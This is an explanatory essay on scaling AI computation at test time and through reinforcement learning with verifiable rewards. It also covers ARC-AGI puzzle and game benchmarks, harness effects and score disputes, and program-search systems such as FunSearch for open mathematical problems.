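All the attempts so far were parallel, meaning each started from the original problem. A model can instead use the same computation in sequence, repeatedly trying to improve its last answer. This could help with a problem that needs a long chain of dependent steps, or one whose solution depends on an idea the model almost never produces when starting from scratch.

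*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) argues that parallel attempts scale poorly over long periods. Citing Brown and colleagues among others, it says that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. In the SWE-bench results, for example, coverage rose by about 17 percentage points, or 50 issues, for each tenfold increase in attempts. On average, each additional issue solved took about 5% more attempts on every issue. Across the whole benchmark, that comes to about 14 more attempts when starting from one attempt per issue, and about 3,500 when starting from 250.

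Sequential methods have not clearly done better, however. According to Rance and colleagues, nobody had shown that these methods let an unmodified model solve problems that parallel attempts would miss. To find out why, the researchers tested three of them. In the first, the model criticises its answer and revises it. In the second, it summarises its work so far and answers again from the summary. In the third, it keeps a pool of 12 answers and reads a random selection from the pool before writing each new answer. The researchers ran each method with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games.

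In 53.8% of runs, the model got stuck within its first four rounds in what Rance and colleagues call an attractor, a set of similar answers that the model is unlikely to leave. Getting stuck is harmless if the answer is right, but the researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of attractors held only wrong answers to questions that the same model got right in another run.

Their remedy was to pick one of three different models at random for each step, since one model may reject an answer that another keeps repeating. This made early attractors 21.2 percentage points less common on average. Sequential search also found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of parallel attempts with the same mixture of models. Two of the three models were much weaker than the third, so the improvement came from variety rather than added strength.

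The gain is small, and it is again in coverage, so using it requires an answer key or a verifier. With simple mixing, the final answers were worse than with the strongest model alone, because the mixture also abandoned correct answers more often. Rance and colleagues improved final accuracy only when they adjusted the mixture during the search, and then by about two percentage points. They did not test the most advanced models.

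Feedback on unfinished answers could help much more. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, study a search that builds an answer of n symbols using a scorer. The scorer estimates how promising each partial answer is, much like the letter-by-letter feedback in the weasel program. If its scores are exact, the search needs about n queries. If they are off by up to some constant factor, it needs roughly n² in the worst case. For 1,000 symbols, that means about a thousand queries or a million, both tiny numbers compared with the number of possible answers. Finding such a scorer is difficult because judging whether half a proof will lead anywhere can be as hard as finishing it.

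Even with a scorer, a search can need too many queries to be practical if the model's usual answers are too far from what the problem needs. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a model trained on general mathematics that, when given a particular conjecture in combinatorics, keeps suggesting approaches that rarely work there. Test-time training tries to avoid this by adjusting the model during the search, so that feedback on early attempts makes later ones more likely to succeed. Golowich and colleagues prove that the search can need far fewer than n² queries if the right distribution of answers belongs to a known and sufficiently small set of possibilities. A model might meet this condition if its training gave it suitable assumptions about the problem, but the proof does not show that any existing model does.

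## Training a model on its own successes

Developers train models in advance more often than they use test-time training. A model trained in advance learns from thousands of practice problems so that it needs fewer attempts at new ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early models that reasoned at length before answering, learned this way. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

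### No success, no signal

RLVR repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

A popular version called GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If r is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the answer's weight in training, called its advantage, is

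A = (r − r̄) / σ.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

If all eight answers are wrong, r and r̄ are both zero, so every advantage is zero (a small constant added to σ avoids dividing by zero) and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce groups with no correct answers. For a problem with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, only about one group in 125 contains a success. If training goes through the practice problems 20 times, the model has a 15% chance of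 ever solving that problem, unless practice on other problems raises its hit rate first.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether cleverer methods get around this. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of the connections in a star-shaped network with ten arms of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The model never found it, so plain reinforcement learning taught it nothing. Three methods meant to help when successes are rare also failed. Two of them reward intermediate steps according to how often a model succeeds when it finishes the answer from there, so no step earns a reward if every attempt fails. Using a stronger model to finish the answers did produce rewards, but the weaker model still failed to learn the task.

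### Better first attempts, narrower coverage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RLVR adds no new abilities. Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on six problem sets, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They treated pass@k at large k as a measure of what a model can do at all.

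The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

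The researchers also followed one training run, using 2,000 practice problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Practice, 1 attempt | Practice, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the practice problems but by only about three points on new problems, and coverage fell on both. The evidence that coverage falls is weaker for short runs. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

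Training can reduce coverage. Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts and method B in 10%. Method A works on most practice problems, so training raises its share to 99.9%. On a problem that only B can solve, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 10% to 0.1%, and the chance of solving it within 128 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 12%.

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every k they tested. This makes sense, because a teacher can supply solutions the model would almost never have produced, while RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself writes.

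They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, without adding new ways of reasoning. The trained model has in effect stored the results of a search that anyone with a verifier could have run on the base model with a few hundred attempts per problem. This saves much computation but would not close a qualitative gap.

### Reasoning or guessing

One objection is that large-k scores reward lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A base model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 attempts, which is weak evidence that it understands probability.

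Cover@τ, a proposed measure, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On new kinds of problems from the same collection, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least 80%. After GRPO training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. The base model's advantage at large k came from problems it solved in fewer than about one attempt in a hundred.

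Guessing probably does inflate the base models' scores on problems with short answers. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve, where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Cover@τ shows that training makes models more reliable, which Yue and colleagues accept, but not that trained models can solve problems their base models cannot.

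### Longer training and hidden gains

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. RLVR often penalises a model for straying too far from a reference copy of itself, and ProRL periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that learning could continue. ProRL reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, especially in areas where the starting model was weak.

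Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim with far more attempts per question, over 16,000 on some tasks. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The starting model and the second ProRL version both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions, and neither solved 793. Of the rest, the trained model alone solved 48 and the starting model alone solved 175.

Some of these differences must be due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 4,096 tries on average has a 37% chance of failing 4,096 times in a row, so it could solve the question in one test and miss it in the next. But if training had made no difference, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. There were more losses than gains, which suggests that long training also narrowed coverage overall.

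Results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the trained model succeeded 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model reached only 30%, compared with 40% for the original. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring one, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues plotted.

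A fall in total coverage can therefore hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses tend to be larger than the gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight practice attempts, its hit rate is probably around 1/8, and it is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Most practice in standard training is on such problems. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the practice problems raised average pass@1 on two test sets from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

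Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, but their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and does not subtract the group average. Training makes the failed answers less likely and other answers more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult problem sets. The result is good evidence that a model can expand its coverage without a teacher, though failing eight times doesn't mean the model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts will fail all eight 43% of the time.

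With their full method, which mostly ignores problems the model already solves, coverage at 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three sets it rose by at most 0.4 points.

### Starting with easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh eventually taught their model to solve the star-shaped network without changing the training algorithm. They made half the practice problems easier, with five arms of five points each. The model had solved none of the ten-arm problems at the start, and it learned to solve about 85% of them. A model trained only on the easier problems solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the improvement came from a method that was learned on easy problems and also worked on hard ones.

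The choice of easier problems mattered. When the easy networks had two arms, the model learned to try two and stop. When they had five very short arms, it learned to look up the answer instead of searching. Neither habit helped on networks with ten long arms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar failure in which the reward stayed at zero until the developers switched to an easier starting task.

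AlphaGo Zero got such a sequence automatically, because its opponent was always a copy of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that this progression from easy to hard is why training by self-play was faster than training on human games. Mathematics problems don't automatically get harder as the model improves, so someone has to find problems of the right difficulty.

Cai and colleagues give a model 256 attempts at each practice problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the first model can solve. The first model learns from these solutions, then practises with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeat the procedure twice more. Before training, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters failed a total of 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After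 training, they solved 226 of these, but the total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so they also failed 38 that they had previously solved.

The 226 problems show that a model can get past its earlier limits, but not that it can do so by training only on its own successes. The teacher wrote only about 60 solutions for each model, yet even a few could introduce a method the model would not have found. Some of the gains may come from presenting answers better. Before training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, got 17.7% of MATH500 right on the first attempt. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model on the same problems, so the starting scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

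*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that the effect of RLVR depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. RLVR mostly makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already do, and is more likely to produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond what it can do. This fits the findings on the star-shaped networks, where the useful practice problems were those the model could solve and that required the same kind of search as the hard ones.

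### When a higher hit rate becomes a new ability

The claim that a solution "already exists" in the base model needs a limit on the number of attempts. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so it could in principle write any answer of permitted length. (Many tests, including those of Yue and colleagues, discard the least likely tokens, which can reduce the chance of some answers to zero.) Without a limit on attempts, every correct proof already exists in every model, just as it exists in Borges's library. Training therefore matters if it raises a hopelessly low success rate to a usable one.

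Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one kind of step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. On a problem with a single such step, the base model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and the trained model needs one. Anyone with a verifier and a modest budget can make up that difference by sampling the base model more times.

Now suppose a problem has ten such steps, the steps are independent, and the verifier checks only the final answer. The base model's chance of solving it is 10⁻³⁰ per attempt, too low for repeated sampling to be practical. The trained model's chance is 1 in 1,024, so it has an even chance of solving the problem within about 710 attempts. Training has therefore created a qualitative gap between the two models, even though the base model could sometimes perform each individual step.

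Checking each step separately changes the result, as it did with the weasel line. The base model then needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and the trained model about 20. So the same improvement in hit rate can merely save time on one task but give the model a new ability on another.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented systems of algebra. In one, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained small models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that required two to five in a row.

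Of the longer problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. The model had practised only single-operation problems, so it can't have memorised the longer solutions. Some models also got worse at single operations they had mastered, which fits the losses Wu and colleagues found.

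These results don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues. Their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts, so on those benchmarks the trained models' combined advantage over all the steps was still small enough for sampling to make up. Longer tasks could produce a much larger difference. But the steps in a real task aren't independent. A model that misreads a question will fail at several steps together, while one that notices its mistakes can recover. If a solution needs an idea the model never has, improving the other steps won't help.

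Studies of the models' internal workings also give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true, since they concern different parts of a model's processing. Neither study measures how many attempts the base model would have needed.

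### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion. The graph search work used models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the overtraining experiments used models of about 7 billion. Chen and colleagues say their results still need checking on larger models and more varied training problems.

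Larger models may benefit more or less than smaller ones. They start out solving many problems more often, so their practice attempts provide more successes to learn from. But they may have less left to gain on standard tests. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, one 14-billion-parameter model gained only 8 questions and lost 23, out of 2,950.

Repeating the comparison for a frontier model would require the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies such as OpenAI generally don't release for their leading models. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the reasoning scores of models such as o1, but those scores can't settle the dispute, because a model's first attempts would improve whether training had given it new abilities or only made its old ones more reliable.

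## The ARC puzzles

The test problems in those experiments resembled the ones the models had practised on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to make such practice of little use.

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, and the second might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Solving the tasks requires only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize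 Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests.

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns limited experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. He regards skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Developers can make a program very skilled at one game by supplying enough practice or hand-written knowledge, so a high score at that game is weak evidence of how well the program would learn another. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

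On this definition, a system that needs a billion trials to solve a puzzle is less intelligent than one that needs three, so brute force can't close a gap in intelligence. It might still let a less intelligent system solve the same puzzles as a more intelligent one, and the ARC competitions provide evidence about that.

### Searching for the rule

Guessing the answer grid is hopeless, since a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings. A better approach is to search through possible rules, written as short programs. The examples then act as a verifier, because any program that produces the wrong second grid for an example can be ruled out.

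The first ARC competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private test tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes how the top two programs both searched for a chain of hand-written grid operations that reproduced a task's examples. The runner-up had 50 operations, which can form 125,000 chains of three steps, 16 billion chains of six, and about 10¹⁷ chains of ten. Such a search works only if the rule can be expressed as a short chain of operations somebody has already written. The winner did not think his solution brought human-level AI any closer.

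Together, the 2020 entries solved many more tasks than the winner did alone. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force program search. The foundation concluded that nearly half the test might be vulnerable to exhaustive search. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a score of 49% was "technically achievable" with such methods in 2020. But the 49% measures coverage, and to score that high, a single program would have needed all the teams' operations and a way to tell which team's answer was right. Choosing the right answer can be hard because several programs can fit all the examples and still disagree about the new grid. For instance, rotating a grid by 180 degrees gives the same result as mirroring it left to right if its top and bottom halves mirror each other. If every example grid has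 that symmetry, the examples can't show which operation is correct.

### Letting a language model write the programs

Large language models did badly on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, well below what program search had already achieved. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combined language models with program search. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task and chose among them by how well they reproduced the examples. This solved 50% of the public test set. ARC Prize gives a score of 43% for a version that used 2,048 programs per task.

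The 2020 programs could use only a fixed list of operations, whereas GPT-4o could use any operation it could write in Python. It could also guess which rules a person might design, so each attempt was far more likely to succeed than a random chain of operations. Greenblatt improved the odds further by giving the model the grids as both images and text, writing worked examples of careful reasoning, and having it revise some of its programs based on their results. According to Redwood Research, he took about six days to reach 50%.

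Part of the jump from 5% to 50% is therefore due to Greenblatt, who studied the puzzles and devised the strategy, and the rest is due to sampling with a fairly good verifier. GPT-4o could solve far more puzzles in thousands of attempts than its single answers suggested, much like the base models in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

### What 172 times as much computation bought

In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the same model with two amounts of computation. Few other ARC results isolate the effect of extra attempts.

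| o3 preview, 100 semi-private tasks | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs for o3 are estimates based on the later price of a related model, o3-pro. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 failed about half as many tasks. Each additional task solved cost roughly $38,000, while the foundation had paid people about $5 per task.

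If o3's score kept rising by the same amount for each tenfold increase in samples, reaching 97.5% would cost about $350,000 per task. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Developers closed the remaining gap by building better models, not by paying for more samples from o3.

ARC Prize argued that computation alone could not explain o3's success, because "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The scores support this only in part. GPT-4o had already reached around 50% with thousands of samples, though a person had designed the method. But o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, so most of its advantage must have come from better attempts. o3 had also trained on 75% of the public training tasks, and OpenAI did not say how much this helped.

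ARC Prize speculated that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, with another model evaluating which were promising. A chain of reasoning in ordinary language cannot be tested by running it on the examples, as a Python program can, so such a search would rely on the other model's evaluations, which might be wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

### A second version to resist search

By then, many low-compute programs combined could score 81% on the private tasks of the original test, which the foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same kind of grids but more demanding rules. A task may require several rules in sequence, or a symbol in the grid may show which rule applies. The foundation had more than 400 people with no special training try the tasks, to make sure that people could solve them. They took about 300 seconds per task on average,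 ten times as long as on the first version.

Lengthening the rules is a simple way to make the puzzles harder for program search, because the examples show only the finished grid and usually don't indicate whether a program's first step is correct. When a rule depends on context, a search is also more likely to find a program that fits the examples for the wrong reason.

Reported scores on ARC-AGI-2 nevertheless rose from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 72.9% for a search system by the engineer Johan Land and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by February 2026. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at a "negligible" cost per task. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was not the version that had scored 75.7% on the first test, so the drop to 3.0% cannot be attributed entirely to harder puzzles.

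More search explains only some of these gains. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, the winning team in the 2025 Kaggle competition, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The team trained a model of 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on artificial puzzles and then adjusted it further on each test puzzle. At that price, it cannot have made anything like o3's thousand attempts. Its advantage came mostly from preparation for this kind of task.

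Land's system relied much more on search. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes how language models propose solutions in words, in code and as images, which makes the attempts less alike. A judge compares the complete reasoning behind each candidate instead of counting votes. But the models were also much better than o3, so separating the effect of search from the effect of better models would require each model's score without the search. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score has the same problem, because the model uses extra computation on each answer in Deep Think mode.

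Extra thinking raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Claude Opus 5, one of the latest models, by about two points, from 88.3% at its "high" setting to 90.4% at its "max" setting. By comparison, nearly 90 points separate either setting from o3. ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases. Computation still matters, however. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

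### Search that happened before the test

"A better model" may itself result from a great deal of search. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, attempt them, check its answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this with millions of puzzles would cover the range of possible tasks so densely that few of the private ones would differ much from those the model had trained on. AlphaGo Zero similarly used a large search during training to improve its judgement in later games.

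The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. It cites reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, which is widely available online, but much weaker evidence that it had practised on millions of artificial puzzles.

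If the foundation is right, the high scores are weaker evidence of learning from a few examples than they seem. They are still evidence that search can close a gap in ability when puzzles are easy to generate and check, because a developer can search once and use the results on every later puzzle. Under Chollet's definition, that practice would count as experience, and a model that needed it would be a less efficient learner than a person who solves the puzzles on first sight.

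### Games that charge for every action

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to find out what the actions do, work out the goal, and then win increasingly difficult levels. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to score commercial models and publishes another 25, which are easier.

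The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)².

Taking twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and taking five times as many scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human number. Later levels count for more than early ones, and beating the human number adds only a small bonus.

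The action limit makes blind trial and error almost worthless. The designers also aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed easier first levels. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries, so a random player would need about 250 tries for an even chance of winning. A computer could easily make that many, but it would earn no credit because it would exceed the action limit long before then.

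Winning a level by luck is also of limited use. One kind of failure described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is completing a level without learning how the game works. Later levels combine the same mechanics in new ways, so a player who doesn't understand them has to get lucky again.

However, ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. A system can search through a million sequences of moves in its own reasoning, or run them in its own copy of the game, without losing any points. To benefit from this, it first has to learn the game's rules well enough to predict what its moves will do. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that do this by writing the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program.

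### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI later used the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

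Some early failures had more to do with strategy than with what the models could see or do. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness (software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools) and 97.1% with one built by researchers who had studied some of the public games. In another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness, so the researchers' strategies didn't help there.

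Memory also made a large difference. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The same model did better without more search because it could build on its earlier conclusions, which many fresh starts could not have replaced.

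On 3 September 2026, the foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

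| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points and lowered the cost with the Standard harness, but made little difference with the Provider Adapter. The best run cost about $340 per game across 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

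The dispute over these numbers began when OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two figures came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers cannot use it. According to TNW, the adapter relies on documented features available to any OpenAI customer. Chollet had already told The Decoder that it was acceptable for different companies to use different settings if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

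The Standard score is more informative for ranking Astra against other companies' models, because every model works under the same conditions. The score with the adapter seems at least as fair for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Neither score establishes general intelligence. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

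Astra's success is hard to explain by brute force within the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Before launch, the foundation expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they won. It now says this is still true of brute-force approaches, but that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

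Harnesses have since helped other models. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, though a model can complete a level without doing so efficiently.

In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra did use search, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Once the simulation was accurate, a plain search could try any number of routes without taking any actions in the game. This worked because the games are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

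## Open problems in mathematics

Like those games, mathematics has the advantage of fully known rules that a computer can apply without error. It also has thousands of open problems, and a system that solves one can't have copied the answer unless someone had already published it.

### Constructions and proofs

Some open problems involve objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is the cap set problem. Each point of a grid has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ subsets, so nobody could try them all. Checking a candidate is easier because any two points have exactly one third point on their line, and simple arithmetic gives its position. To check a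 set of 512 points, a computer works out the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirms that none is in the set.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that most open problems require proving a general statement rather than finding an object. A proof checker such as Lean makes exact checking possible for many of these problems too, once someone has written the statement in the checker's language.

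A search gets more feedback when it is looking for a construction than when it is looking for a proof. A cap set of 500 points is better than one of 499, so a search can keep small improvements, as natural selection does. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that every step of an unfinished proof is valid, but not that those steps bring the proof closer to completion.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs that build mathematical objects. For cap sets, it works like this:

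1. A person writes a scorer and most of a program. The program adds points one at a time and skips any that would complete a line. The missing part is a short function that decides which points to try first.
2. The system picks a few high-scoring versions of this function and asks a language model to write a better one.
3. It runs the new version, counts the points in the resulting cap set and throws away versions that crash or break the rules.
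4. It stores the rest in a database, which supplies the examples for the next round.

The database keeps several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

The largest cap set anyone had found in eight dimensions had 496 points. FunSearch found a program that built one with 512, using on the order of a million samples from a language model, which is almost nothing compared with the roughly 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points. People chose to search short programs rather than arbitrary lists of points, which have no pattern to exploit. That choice was part of the solution, because a short program can only describe a set with a regular structure, and large cap sets tend to have one. Asking a language model directly for a large cap set does not work. In FunSearch, the model proposed plausible changes to the program, and a scorer made up for the model's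 unreliability.

### AlphaEvolve and what each part contributes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system compiles, scores and ranks new programs, then returns only the best correct ones to the database.

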